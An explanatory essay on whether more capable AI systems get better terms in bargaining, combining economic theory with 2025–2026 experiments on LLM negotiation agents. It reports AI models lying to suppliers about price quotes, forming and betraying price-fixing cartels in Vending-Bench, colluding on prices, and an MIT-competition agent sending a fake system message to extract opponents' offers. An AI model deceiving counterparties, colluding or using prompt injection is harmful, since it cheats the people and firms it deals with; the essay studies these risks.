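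In October 2026 OpenAI refuted a much better-known assumption of this kind, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT, a basic logic problem, takes exponential time in the number of variables. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gave another refutation. These results do not undermine the densest subgraph assumption, because the hypothesis was about the hardest cases of 3-SAT, whereas the assumption is about typical cases of a different problem. And although the new algorithms beat exponential time, they are still far slower than the polynomial-time algorithm a buyer would need.

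The refutation is also narrower than its fame suggests. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow writes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, that OpenAI's algorithm gives nothing new for some other famous hard problems, such as finding the shortest route through a set of cities. It also has no practical use for 3-SAT. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm tries every possibility on any input that fits into a computer's memory.

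A direct attack on the densest subgraph assumption could still succeed. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a list of results by an internal OpenAI model as of 7 October, has 40 entries in theoretical computer science. None of their titles mentions the problem, but that is only weak evidence that it is still hard. Because AI has settled many old questions in the past year, a seller with something to hide can take less reassurance than in 2012 from the fact that nobody has found a fast algorithm.

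The seller doesn't need to be cleverer than the buyer to do this. The bank only needs to know which assets are lemons when the buyer doesn't, and to choose which assets go into which product, so a human seller could set such a trap for an AGI. Greater ability would help with inventing new kinds of trap, and with detecting traps small enough to find by brute-force computation.

### What skill cannot overcome

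If the buyer knows that another dealer will sell them an identical machine for 85, no seller can get more than 85, however skilled. The surplus shrinks to 25, so a seller with a weight of 0.7 now gets 77.50, which is less than the 80 an evenly matched seller would get with no rival.

Competition protects people against a high price much better than against bad terms. If two sellers keep undercutting each other, the price falls to what the machine costs them. But Tirole shows that the buyer generally still has to look for problems in the contract. Once the buyer has signed, only one seller can fix the machine. Sellers may even bid below cost to win the sale, because they expect to recover some of the loss when they charge for the fix.

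Some market rules leave no room for one side to outwit the other. When a shop charges everyone the price on the label, customers cannot haggle and the shop cannot find out what each of them would pay. In a second-price auction, which William Vickrey analysed in 1961, bidders submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. If a machine is worth 100 to you, your best bid is 100, whatever anyone else does. If the best rival bid is 85, you would still pay 85 if you bid 90, and bidding 80 would lose you a deal worth 15. Even a brilliant rival cannot do better than bid what the machine is worth to them. But the rules protect only people who know what the machine is worth to them, and only if the seller does not slip in a fake bid of 99 to raise the price.

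### Refusing to deal

People who expect an AGI to outwit them can refuse to deal with it. George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) shows how wariness of better-informed sellers can stop trade entirely. Suppose used cars are worth between 0 and 100 to their owners, with all values equally likely, and 50% more to buyers. Only the owners know which cars are good. At a price of 60, the owners of cars worth more than 60 keep them, so the cars on sale are worth an average of 30 to their owners and 45 to buyers, who therefore won't pay 60. The same happens at every other price, so no cars are sold, even though every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

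Refusing is the right policy when an AGI offers you a purely speculative trade. Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey proved in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge* (1982) that rational traders who start from the same beliefs, and who have already made every trade that suits them both, will not trade again just because one of them has learned something new. If an AGI offers to buy your shares for 50, the offer is evidence that they are worth more. Refusing costs you nothing, because the trade could only move money from one side to the other. But if you refuse to buy a machine you need, you give up your part of the surplus that the trade would create.

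The abler party also loses when people refuse its terms. Arora and colleagues assume that buyers who cannot check for a booby trap will expect one and pay less. In one example, a bank with an average number of lemons wants to turn its mortgages into cash. Keeping them all would cost the bank 9% of what they would be worth with no lemons among them. It loses only 2.3% if it sells derivatives that buyers can check, but 8.5% if buyers can't check them, which is nearly as much as if it sold nothing.

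Tirole similarly found that if the buyer's bargaining power is below a certain level, talks sometimes break down because the seller can't tell how worried the buyer is and asks too much. An AGI would therefore have a commercial reason to reassure people, for instance by offering a guarantee or building up a record of honouring the spirit of its contracts. It would have less reason to reassure people who don't realise that they are at a disadvantage, since they will deal anyway.

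### How big does the gap have to be?

Elchanan Ben-Porath's *Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (1993) studies two players who repeatedly play the same zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Each chooses a simple machine to play for them, and a machine's complexity is its number of internal states. Ben-Porath proved that in the long run, the player with the more complex machine has almost no advantage unless that machine is exponentially more complex than the other.

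Matching pennies shows why. Both players show heads or tails, and one of them wins if the coins match. Suppose the weaker player picks a random sequence of 20 moves and keeps repeating it, which takes a machine with 20 states. An opponent who learned the sequence could win every round. But there are about a million such sequences, so a machine that can remember any one of them needs about a million states. For a sequence of 100 moves, it needs about 10^30.

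That gives the weaker player little protection against a computer, because remembering 100 moves takes only 100 bits of memory, and 100 bits can be in about 10^30 different states. A memorised sequence therefore won't keep someone safe from an AGI, although tossing a fair coin before every move would make them completely safe, because no opponent can predict it. But the theorem covers contests of prediction in which one side's gain is the other's loss. In most bargaining, such as selling a house, both sides lose if they fail to agree, so tossing a coin is little help.

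### Which transactions are exposed?

When people buy ordinary goods that they can judge before paying, and that several sellers offer at public prices, buying from an AGI changes almost nothing as long as the sellers keep competing. People can also avoid betting or trading shares short-term against an AGI without giving up anything important.

People are more exposed to a better negotiator in one-off deals with no close substitute, such as selling a small business, settling a lawsuit or negotiating a salary. The outcome of these deals depends heavily on a hidden reservation price and on who can wait longer. A well-informed person can lose at most their share of the surplus. That can still be a lot of money, but it is limited, so each new generation of AGI has less left to gain.

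The most dangerous deals are long contracts that are hard to leave and products too complex to check, such as loans, pensions and the software that a company runs on. People sign these before they know what they will need, and they pay for any surprises once leaving has become expensive. They can lose more than they hoped to gain from the deal. An AGI better than its predecessor at foreseeing problems and drafting terms could therefore keep making such contracts worse for people long after it could gain nothing more on price.

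## Do more capable AI systems already get better deals?

AI models already buy, sell and haggle, so researchers can test whether more capable models get better terms. Nearly all of the experiments from 2025 and 2026 use large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind Claude and ChatGPT. Most of the experiments concern prices, which are easy to compare. They provide little evidence about long contracts and products that buyers can't check, where a more capable party could do the most harm.

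### A market for employees' belongings

In December 2025, 69 employees at Anthropic's San Francisco office let AI agents trade their belongings for them (Anthropic, *Project Deal*, 2026). Claude interviewed each employee for under ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Each agent had $100 to spend. For a week, the agents posted listings, haggled and closed deals on the company's Slack without consulting the people they represented. Afterwards the employees met and swapped the goods.

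Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once, with the same people and the same goods. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model at the time. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of getting an agent that ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Only one of the four markets was real, an all-Opus one, and the employees did not learn which until they had answered a survey about all four. Agents in the real market made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total.

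People represented by Opus completed about two more deals than people represented by Haiku. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying. Each difference is about a fifth of the median price, $12, or an eighth of the mean price, $20.05. The two differences add up, so an item should cost about $5 more when Opus sells it to Haiku than when Haiku sells it to Opus. One seller's broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was selling and $38 when Haiku was.

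Because Anthropic assigned the models at random, the difference can't come from keener traders choosing the better model. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, since it would produce price gaps this large only about 3% of the time for sellers and 1.5% for buyers. But the agents chose their own trading partners, and Anthropic points out that if Opus was better at spotting good opportunities, the figures might overstate its effect on price, though the person it represents would still be better off.

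Other effects were harder to detect. An item that Opus listed was 6.6 percentage points more likely to sell, a difference just short of statistical significance. Employees who told their agents to bargain hard did not get clearly better results. As buyers, they didn't pay less. As sellers, they got about $6 more per item, but almost all of that came from the higher asking prices they had named in their interviews.

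The employees hardly noticed which model they had. They rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), and the averages were 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's, although they could see both sets. Anthropic worries that people with weaker agents might lose out without realising it.

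That worry is reasonable, but the survey is too small to settle it. Even if 60% of people preferred what Opus got them, a sample of 28 would usually not detect the preference. The stakes were also low, and someone who doesn't notice losing a couple of dollars on an old plush toy might well notice losing a similar percentage on a house.

The participants were volunteers from the company that makes both models, and they were trading with colleagues. One asked his agent to be nice and not to haggle. A market of strangers or competing firms would probably be harsher, which could widen the gap between strong and weak agents.

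### Stronger and weaker models from the same company

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, found a similar advantage in a simulated supply chain. A buyer who knows how strong demand is bargains with a seller who doesn't. They have to agree on a quantity and a total payment, and each round of delay makes the deal worth less to both. In one part of the study, the two sides used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and the weaker GPT-5-mini in every combination. The buyer's average share of the surplus was as follows:

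| | GPT-5.2 buys | GPT-5-mini buys |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.2 sells** | 37.9% | 35.2% |
| **GPT-5-mini sells** | 52.3% | 41.9% |

A GPT-5.2 seller conceded 35.2% of the surplus to a GPT-5-mini buyer. When the models swapped roles, the GPT-5-mini seller conceded 52.3%. For the machine in the earlier example, with a surplus of 40, the prices would be about 86 and 79. GPT-5.2 got more as a seller partly by holding out longer.

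The seller's ability mattered more than the buyer's. A seller who switched to the weaker model lost 14.4 percentage points of the surplus against a GPT-5.2 buyer, while a buyer who made the same switch lost only 2.7 points against a GPT-5.2 seller.

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern with older models. Their AI agents haggled over real cars, electronics and houses. The seller knew the estimated wholesale cost, and the buyer had a budget. Compared with negotiations in which both sides used DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest models in the study, a buyer using a weaker model paid 1% to 2% more, and a seller using a weaker model received 7% to 14% less. The seller's costs were the same either way, so its profit must have fallen by a larger percentage than its revenue.

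It's not clear why ability should matter more in selling than in buying, and in Project Deal it mattered about equally in both. Zhu and colleagues also compared six sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model, the largest with 64 times as many parameters as the smallest. Larger versions got better prices as both buyers and sellers.

Bargaining harder did not always earn more money. OpenAI's o3 was the best in the study at moving the price in its favour, but it often failed to reach a deal. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 conceded slightly more per sale but completed more sales, and each made over ten times the total profit of GPT-3.5, the weakest model.

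Weak models also made deals that were worse than no deal. Liang and Xu told every agent to refuse contracts that would lose it money. Models in the weakest of their three tiers still agreed to contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle tier and none for the top tier. Almost all of these contracts involved two older models that do not reason before they answer. In Zhu and colleagues' study, the smaller Qwen model went over budget in about 12% of cases. Some buyer agents revealed their budget when the seller asked, then agreed to pay more than the list price.

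A person whose agent makes such mistakes can lose money outright, even against a mediocre opponent. Better models make these errors much less often, so buying a better agent protects people from them whether or not it also wins a larger share of the surplus.

### Models from different companies

Capability predicts how good a deal a model gets less well when the models come from different companies. Liang and Xu also had three companies' top models bargain with one another. Google's Gemini-3-Pro captured 66.7% of the surplus as a buyer and 47.9% as a seller, while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 captured 54.7% as a buyer and 43.3% as a seller. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max captured only 27.3% as a seller, although it was about as good as the others at finding efficient deals when both sides used the same model.

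Liang and Xu conclude that which company made a model predicts who gets the surplus more reliably than the model's capability rank does. Because all three models were flagships, the matches between companies support the slightly narrower claim that models of similar standing can bargain very differently. They don't show a clearly weaker model from one company beating a clearly stronger one from another.

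The differences seem to come partly from bargaining style. Gemini's opening offers tended to give it 82% to 92% of the surplus, while Qwen's prices as a seller tended to be its costs plus a margin. Some of this could be due to how each company trains its models, but Liang and Xu could not identify the cause.

The users' instructions mattered more than the model's maker or rank. Each prompt stated how much the agent and its opponent lost from delay. In matches between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, the buyer's share of the surplus ranged from about 26% when the seller was more patient, meaning it lost less from delay, to about 67% when the buyer was. Changing which model was selling moved the buyer's share by only 17 percentage points. This partly fits the bargaining theory in which patience determines the split. Across all matches in which both sides used the same model, however, buyers facing a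 much more patient seller got about 40% of the surplus, while the theory predicts 13%.

In all these matches, a model's score depends on its opponent. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, avoided this problem by testing 13 models against the same simulated opponent, whose hidden reservation price and rules of behaviour they wrote. Each model played 1,800 price negotiations in this benchmark, called TERMS-Bench. The table shows the average share of the surplus that some of the models won, counting a failed deal as zero.

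| Negotiator | Share of the surplus |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 66% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 64% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 64% |
| GPT-5.5 | 61% |
| GPT-5.4 | 53% |
| Simple program that concedes 30% each time | 39% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19% |

All but one of the 13 models closed more than 90% of the deals that could benefit both sides, so counting deals hardly distinguishes them. Their shares of the surplus varied more, but more capable models did not always get larger shares. The newer Opus did slightly worse than its predecessor, and Gemma, a fairly small model that anyone can download, matched Google's much more capable Gemini. But GPT-5.5 clearly beat GPT-5.4. GPT-4o-mini, by far the least capable model in the group, did worse than a program that just moves 30% of the way towards its own limit with every offer.

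### Advantages that the models did not use

Several experiments suggest that AI models are surprisingly bad at using a good outside option or knowledge of the other side's limit.

*LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) had four small OpenAI models negotiate the price of a house, with each model playing both sides. The seller would accept no less than $225,000, and the buyer would pay no more than $235,000. Pairs of people given the same task had typically settled at the midpoint, $230,000. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini typically settled at $225,000, which gave the seller none of the $10,000 between the two limits.

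Shah and colleagues then gave one side a better outside option and more time. This had little effect on how the models bargained. With a full description of the house, GPT-4o-mini still settled at $225,000 when the seller had the stronger position, and GPT-4.1-nano settled at $235,000 when the buyer had it. Some models conceded more from the stronger position than from the weaker one.

The paper also says that bargaining does not improve with better models. That is too broad a conclusion to draw from four small models by one company, and the later experiments with GPT-5.2 and Claude contradict it. But the models' failure to respond to leverage is striking, because the prompt told them how strong each side's position was.

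Better models made a similar mistake when they knew more than their opponents. Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, had five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, bargain against themselves over cheap goods such as rice and soap. In some trials, one side knew both reservation prices, while the other knew only its own and the range its opponent's fell in. The informed side should have done better, but with all five models it got only 28% to 42% of the surplus as a seller and 32% to 37% as a buyer.

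Opening offers explain much of this. In about two thirds of trials, the uninformed agent opened with a price beyond the other side's limit because it didn't know what that limit was. The informed agent opened more modestly and conceded more. It also tended to mislead its opponent about its own reservation price, but gained nothing from doing so.

The models in TERMS-Bench were no better at profiting from information. Each got a share 1 to 6 percentage points smaller when the simulated opponent's wording gave real clues to its attitude than when it gave none, though for some models the difference could be due to chance. Friendly wording led the models to concede too much, and pressure disrupted their bargaining. The researchers also told each model exactly how likely each type of opponent was, given the offers so far. For Opus 4.7, this closed only 1% of the gap between its results and the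 best possible play.

A more capable successor might not share these weaknesses, and there is plenty of room for improvement. Even the best-scoring model in TERMS-Bench took only about three quarters of what an ideal strategy would have taken from the same opponent in the deals it closed.

### AI against people

None of these experiments had an AI negotiate with a person, and tactics that work on an AI may not work on people. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) notes that some models get low prices from other models through odd moves that would probably stall with a human. There is much less direct evidence from negotiations between AI and people, and it doesn't show that AI models generally get better terms.

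The most relevant study is probably one by Chen and Huang (2026), in which human retailers negotiated wholesale prices and quantities with AI suppliers. In most conditions, the results looked like those of negotiations between people. The AI suppliers got higher prices only when the retailer bore the risk of unsold stock and the two sides could exchange offers but not talk. This account comes from *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026), which also reports a separate experiment in which people bargained for money against a GPT-based agent.

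In Fu and colleagues' experiment, two players divided 100 points over at most three rounds of offers, and the points lost value with each round. Participants played ten games and received 40 yen for every point they won in one randomly chosen game. Some played against other people and some against the AI. In a third group, the AI's winnings could go to another participant.

People made less generous offers to the AI than to other people. The chance that its winnings would go to a human did not significantly change this, but it did make people more willing to accept an unfair offer from the AI. The study examined people's behavior, so it provides little evidence about the AI's skill. The results do suggest that people would accept worse offers from an AI with a human owner than from an independent one, whose earnings benefit no one else.

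An AI's reputation may also affect what people accept. Fu and colleagues describe experiments by Shen and Jin (2024) in which people imagined haggling as consumers. Participants adjusted their counteroffers less when the other side was an algorithm, because they assumed its price was more accurate and better informed. The effect was especially strong among people from poorer backgrounds. Looking clever may therefore help a seller by reducing haggling, even though Tirole's model showed that it may lead a buyer to pay more for a standard contract.

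A competition at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) may provide a larger body of evidence. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) invited people from around the world to write instructions for AI negotiators, then had the resulting agents bargain with one another. They also let people negotiate against the agents. As of an early version of the paper, 259 people had completed 1,550 of these human-AI negotiations, and the researchers were still collecting data. From this part, they highlight that people and AI agents tended to agree about which negotiators were pleasant to deal with, a result about impressions rather than prices.

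Other studies compare people with AI models without having them bargain with each other. Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, had groups of three trade coloured chips that were worth different amounts to each player. The 216 human participants kept their gains as real money. In the medium-difficulty version, groups of people achieved 59% of the highest possible total gain and groups of GPT-4o agents achieved 62%. The people proposed fairer trades and rejected more offers, while GPT-4o made cautious offers that its counterparts usually accepted. GPT-4o's generosity might have greatly reduced its gains against people, but the study included no mixed groups.

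*Choose Your Agent* (2026) describes a version of the chip game in which people could take an AI's advice, have it coach them, or let it play for them. Letting it play had an advantage over the other two options, and the researchers examined how much of that advantage arose because people altered the AI's proposals.

### Procurement and shopping

Large companies already use AI negotiators. Walmart uses software from Pactum to negotiate with thousands of suppliers. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) names Maersk and Vodafone as users of similar systems, but gives no savings figures for any of them.

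Even a large saving would be hard to interpret. Vaccaro and colleagues explain that Walmart's system renegotiates contracts that its human negotiators could not handle one by one. Without the system, those contracts would probably not be renegotiated. A saving would then show that negotiating is worthwhile when it costs almost nothing, which matters to a company with thousands of suppliers, but not that the AI negotiates better than a person.

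An agent has to know what its principal wants before it can bargain. *Visa tested AI shopping agents* (Roberts, 2026) describes a test of this that the payments company Visa published in November 2026. Visa asked 22 AI agents to buy a television, a laptop and a hair appliance. Each shopper, played by another AI, had a list of needs but mentioned only some of them, so the agent had to ask about the rest. The agents bought something suitable only about 57% of the time. Many bought the wrong product, and others never suggested a suitable one.

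Better models also did better in this test. The two best agents, from Google and Meta, succeeded 82% of the time. The five most expensive agents averaged 67% and the five cheapest 50%. But the test involved no haggling over price, so it measures how well an agent understands its own side rather than how well it handles the other side.

The same problem occurred in Project Deal when, after a short interview, one employee's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned.

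Agents can also miss a good price that is available to them. Nordqvist (2026), in *AI shopping agents missed better unit prices*, reports on an experiment by Davood Wadi and Yu Ma of McGill University, in which eight models chose between packs of coffee and had to request each piece of information separately. With a vaguely worded goal, they picked the lowest price per unit of weight in 89% of sessions when look-ups were free, but in only 29% when each look-up carried a simulated cost of $10. They often didn't ask how much the pack weighed. When clearly instructed to find the lowest price by weight, they picked it in 83% of sessions despite the cost. Any of these models could have done the division, so a seller may be able to gain an advantage over a capable agent just by making the relevant facts tedious to find.

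People also need more from an agent than a low price. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) points out that an agent could close every deal and still fail in its duties to the person it represents, for instance by giving away private information. Deal rate and surplus, the usual measures of bargaining success, would not directly reveal this failure.

### Does general capability predict bargaining success?

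More capable AI systems do get better deals when the gap in capability is large. A model that miscalculates its own profit or loses track of its budget will do badly against almost anyone, and better models make fewer of these mistakes. Among models from the same company, the stronger one has also usually won more of the surplus. Among the best models, though, general ability only weakly predicts which one gets the better deal, and three other influences can matter at least as much.

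How well an AI system bargains depends partly on whether it was built for the task. In Qian and colleagues' chip game, the best results came from a simple program that estimated what each chip was worth to the other players and proposed the trade with the highest expected gain for itself. Groups of these programs achieved 74% to 80% of the possible total, well above both the people and GPT-4o, though the program could only play this game. Two models newer than GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, could not reliably propose valid trades.

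Training also affects the deals a model gets. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small model, to maximise its profit from bargaining. It got better deals than before but became less honest. When the researchers trained the buyer and seller together, both bargained more aggressively instead of learning to cooperate. Sellers came out ahead, and the total value of the deals fell.

An agent's instructions also affect how well it negotiates. Every agent in the early version of the MIT competition ran on the same model, GPT-4o-mini, so differences in model ability could not explain the results. The overall winner's instructions made it prepare systematically before each negotiation by working out what it wanted and when it should walk away. Agents with warm, friendly instructions reached more deals but got less out of each one. A successful agent called Inject+Voss sent its opponents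 a fake system message that tricked them into listing their planned offers, from first to last.

This seems to conflict with Project Deal, where aggressive instructions made no clear difference. The comparison isn't exact, because people in the competition could test and refine their instructions over several rounds, while Anthropic's employees made a few remarks in a short interview. Anthropic acknowledges that other research has also found that instructions matter.

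The results so far are therefore weak evidence of how well an AGI would bargain if its designer wanted it to bargain well. Most of the models were general assistants that had not been trained specifically to win negotiations, and the strongest of them, such as Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, are no longer the best available. Miceli-Barone and colleagues made a small model a tougher and less honest bargainer just by rewarding it for profit. An AGI that builds a successor could deliberately do the same, whether or not the successor is more intelligent in other ways.

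## What changes when the abler party can produce more agents?

Nearly all the negotiations described so far had one negotiator on each side. An AGI that can run copies of itself or build new agents has more ways to gain, some of which work even if no single copy bargains better than a person.

### Copies that compare notes

The seller in the earlier example has a cost of 60 and doesn't know whether a buyer's limit is 100 or 85. If seven buyers in ten have the higher limit, asking for 100 gains 28 on average, more than the 25 from the safe price of 85. But the seller needs to know the proportions to choose the better price, because 85 gains more when fewer than 62.5% of buyers have the higher limit.

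A person who asks ten buyers to pay 100 can estimate the proportion who will refuse only to within about 28 percentage points. If a thousand copies of an AGI each ask one buyer and pool the answers, they can estimate it to within about 3. All the copies now ask for 100, though none has become better at haggling. Buyers with the higher limit pay 15 more than they would have at the cautious price, and those with the lower limit go without a machine.

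Testing whether buyers will pay more also costs a seller with many copies little relative to its profit. If only half the buyers had the higher limit, each test would cost the seller 5 on average, which is a fifth of the profit for someone selling one machine. For a seller of a million machines, a thousand tests would cost 5,000 out of a profit of about 25 million. Similarly, a person may settle only one injury claim in a lifetime, while the other party's copies may have settled several hundred that morning.

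Pooled records could also show which phrases and reply times are common among buyers with a high price limit. This may be the best way to make guesses about individual buyers accurate enough to be profitable.

Hadfield and Koh argue in *An Economy of AI Agents* that this kind of learning favours large firms. A firm can copy an improvement to all its agents, and the agents keep improving with more data long after a human would have stopped learning. If a firm's costs fall as it grows, the market tends to end up with fewer firms. That could hurt people more than the learning itself, because each firm that disappears leaves them with one fewer outside option.

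Each copy of today's models has a limited working memory, and what one copy learns reaches the others only if someone records it for them or trains the model on it. Identical copies also share weaknesses. A trick like the fake system message from the MIT competition could work on every copy until the owner fixed the weakness, and customers can tell each other which tricks work.

### When the other shop is a copy

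People's best protection against a skilled seller is a second seller. But suppose an independent AGI runs both sellers' shops through copies that share its goals and bank account. Neither copy gains by undercutting the other, so they don't need a secret agreement to keep the price at 100. A customer who leaves the first shop and finds the same price in the second may conclude that 100 is the going rate. A human who owned both shops could do the same, but the AGI can open the second for little more than the cost of running another copy.

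Copies could also make a bluff more convincing. Andon Labs, which tests AI models by having them run simulated vending machines, caught Claude Opus 5.5 inventing price quotes. *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus was paying $1.35 for each soda but told a new supplier that its current one charged $1.00, a discount it had requested but not received. The new supplier matched the false price. A more careful supplier might have phoned the competitor to check, but an AGI could have a copy pose as the competitor and answer. Copies could also place the fake bids that spoil a second-price auction.

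### Do AI sellers keep prices up without an agreement?

Agents that work for different firms have a reason to undercut each other. Suppose two sellers with costs of 60 compete for one customer a week, who will pay up to 100. If both charge 100 and share the sales equally, each gains 20 a week on average. A seller who cuts the price to 99 gains 39 this week, but starts a price war that leaves both with almost nothing. Keeping the price at 100 is worth more if 20 ÷ (1 − δ) is greater than 39, where δ is the weekly discount factor. This requires a δ above 0.49. With five sellers, each gains only 8 a week, so δ must be above 0.79.

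Software can change prices every minute, so sellers can retaliate a minute after a rival cuts its price. Money earned a minute later is worth almost as much as money earned now, so the discount factor between rounds is nearly 1. In theory, even a large group of sellers could then keep the price high, but a low price is also consistent with the theory.

*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) describes 42 runs in which two agents based on GPT-4 set prices for rival firms over 300 rounds. The instructions told each agent to maximise its firm's long-run profit, without mentioning coordination or revealing that the rival was a computer. The agents could communicate only through their prices, yet prices settled above the competitive level. Under one set of instructions, profits came close to what a monopolist who owned both firms would have earned.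 Under another, which pointed out that a lower price usually sells more, prices were lower but still above the competitive level.

The agents' notes suggested that they feared a price war. To test whether this fear affected prices, Fish and colleagues returned to earlier points in the runs and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agents then set substantially higher prices. An updated version of the paper reports that the main results also hold for GPT-5.2, so the problem persisted in a more capable model.

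Two identical agents are an easy case for collusion. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, varied the sellers, mostly using the open model DeepSeek-R1. They instructed "patient" agents to maximise profit over a long period and "short-sighted" ones to consider only the present.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
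| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more market data than the other | 7% |
| One larger model, one smaller, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Most kinds of difference between sellers weakened their price coordination, but a difference in ability hardly did. The larger model set the high price and the smaller one followed. Prices might therefore stay high in a market shared by an AGI and its less capable predecessors.

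Adding a fifth seller does not always restore competition. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026), five firms all running on GPT-4 kept prices above the competitive level, and each earned at least its competitive profit. The firms chose how much to produce rather than what to charge, so the result doesn't directly contradict Keppo and colleagues.

Sellers can also avoid competing by staying out of each other's markets. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which two AI-run firms could each sell two goods. Without communicating, each stopped selling the good that the other could make more cheaply.

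How a firm uses a model can matter as much as which model it uses. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) studied markets for identical goods, where the cheapest seller gets every customer. Agents that saw the full price history and set a new price every round could keep prices high. Agents that saw only a summary and chose a mixture of prices for the next 25 rounds drifted towards the competitive price when they faced each other. When agents with different set-ups competed, one sometimes set a high price and the other learned to sell just below it, so both charged more than their costs.

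High prices alone don't prove that sellers are coordinating. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) points out that prices can also stay high because the agents have misread their market, with nobody ready to punish a price cut. A more capable successor that understood the market better might start undercutting its rivals if the high price came from such a mistake, but it might enforce the price more reliably if the sellers were coordinating.

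A designer can also push agents towards coordination, perhaps without meaning to. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that agents coordinated more steadily after researchers improved their instructions over several rounds, and kept doing so in markets with different demand. Hadfield and Koh suggest that a company might even sell competing firms agents that are good at keeping prices high together. The firms would not need to contact one another.

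### Cartels among vending machines

In the experiments above, agents could communicate only through prices. Andon Labs' Vending-Bench Arena lets agents email each other. Several models run vending machines at the same location for a simulated year, and each tries to make as much money as it can.

The models often used the emails to propose cartels, but not all of them kept to the agreements. Reece (2026), quoting TechCrunch, describes a game in which three models bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle. GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded the others to charge at least $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14. Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its games. It also broke 11 truces across its runs, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, and at one point recognised that price-fixing could violate American antitrust law.

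Unlike its predecessor, Opus 5.5 rejected collusion each of the roughly thirty times it considered it, although it still lied to suppliers. Its two rivals in those games, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7, did not collude either. GPT-6 Sol won three of the four games, so a model could do well without a cartel.

These are a few simulated games between models that were trying to beat each other and so had a reason to break their word. Evidence from real markets is scarcer. Assad and others, cited by Keppo and colleagues, studied pricing software and found that margins rose only when all the local competitors had adopted it. That software predates today's language models, but the finding fits the experiments, in which a single seller with a different approach was enough to spoil the coordination.

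### A delegate for one bargain

An AGI can also build an agent to negotiate a single deal, with whatever limits suit that deal. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling explained why someone might want a negotiator with less freedom than they have. The other side has to give way or lose the deal if it knows that the negotiator can't give way.

For the machine with reservation prices of 60 and 100, evenly matched parties would agree on 80. If the seller instead sends a program that can't accept less than 90, and the buyer can verify this limit, the buyer can either pay 90 and gain 10 or have no deal. The buyer pays, and the seller gains 30 instead of 20. If the buyer can't verify the limit, the program gives the seller no advantage, because any seller could claim to have one. The seller could even lose the sale, if the limit is real and the disbelieving buyer won't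 go above 80.

The buyer can use the same tactic. If the buyer's delegate can't pay more than 70, the two delegates can't agree on a price, and the surplus of 40 is lost. Whoever commits first has the advantage, since the other side can see the commitment before choosing its own delegate. An AGI that can build and test a delegate in seconds would usually be first.

In *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (1987), Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd found that two parties can each have a reason to delegate, yet both end up worse off when they do. In their model, two firms choose how much to produce, and each owner can reward a manager partly for sales instead of only for profit. A manager rewarded for sales produces more, which makes the rival cut back. With identical firms and straight-line demand, an owner who alone rewards sales earns 12.5% more. If both owners reward sales, each firm produces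 a fifth more and earns 28% less than if neither had. Customers benefit from the lower price, whereas no one benefits if delegates bargaining over a single machine reach deadlock.

Owners can shape human managers only so far, because managers have preferences of their own. Hadfield and Koh note that an AI's designer has more freedom, and they warn of a "race to the bottom" in which both sides build increasingly stubborn agents and destroy the surplus they are bargaining over.

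The delegate in this tactic doesn't need much intelligence. Anyone can read a ten-line program that rejects offers below 90, but nobody can yet read a large neural network well enough to be sure what it will refuse. Against a human, an AGI would probably do best with the ten-line program, which a human could also write. The AGI's advantage would be in choosing the right limit, since a floor of 90 is useless against a buyer who would pay only 85.

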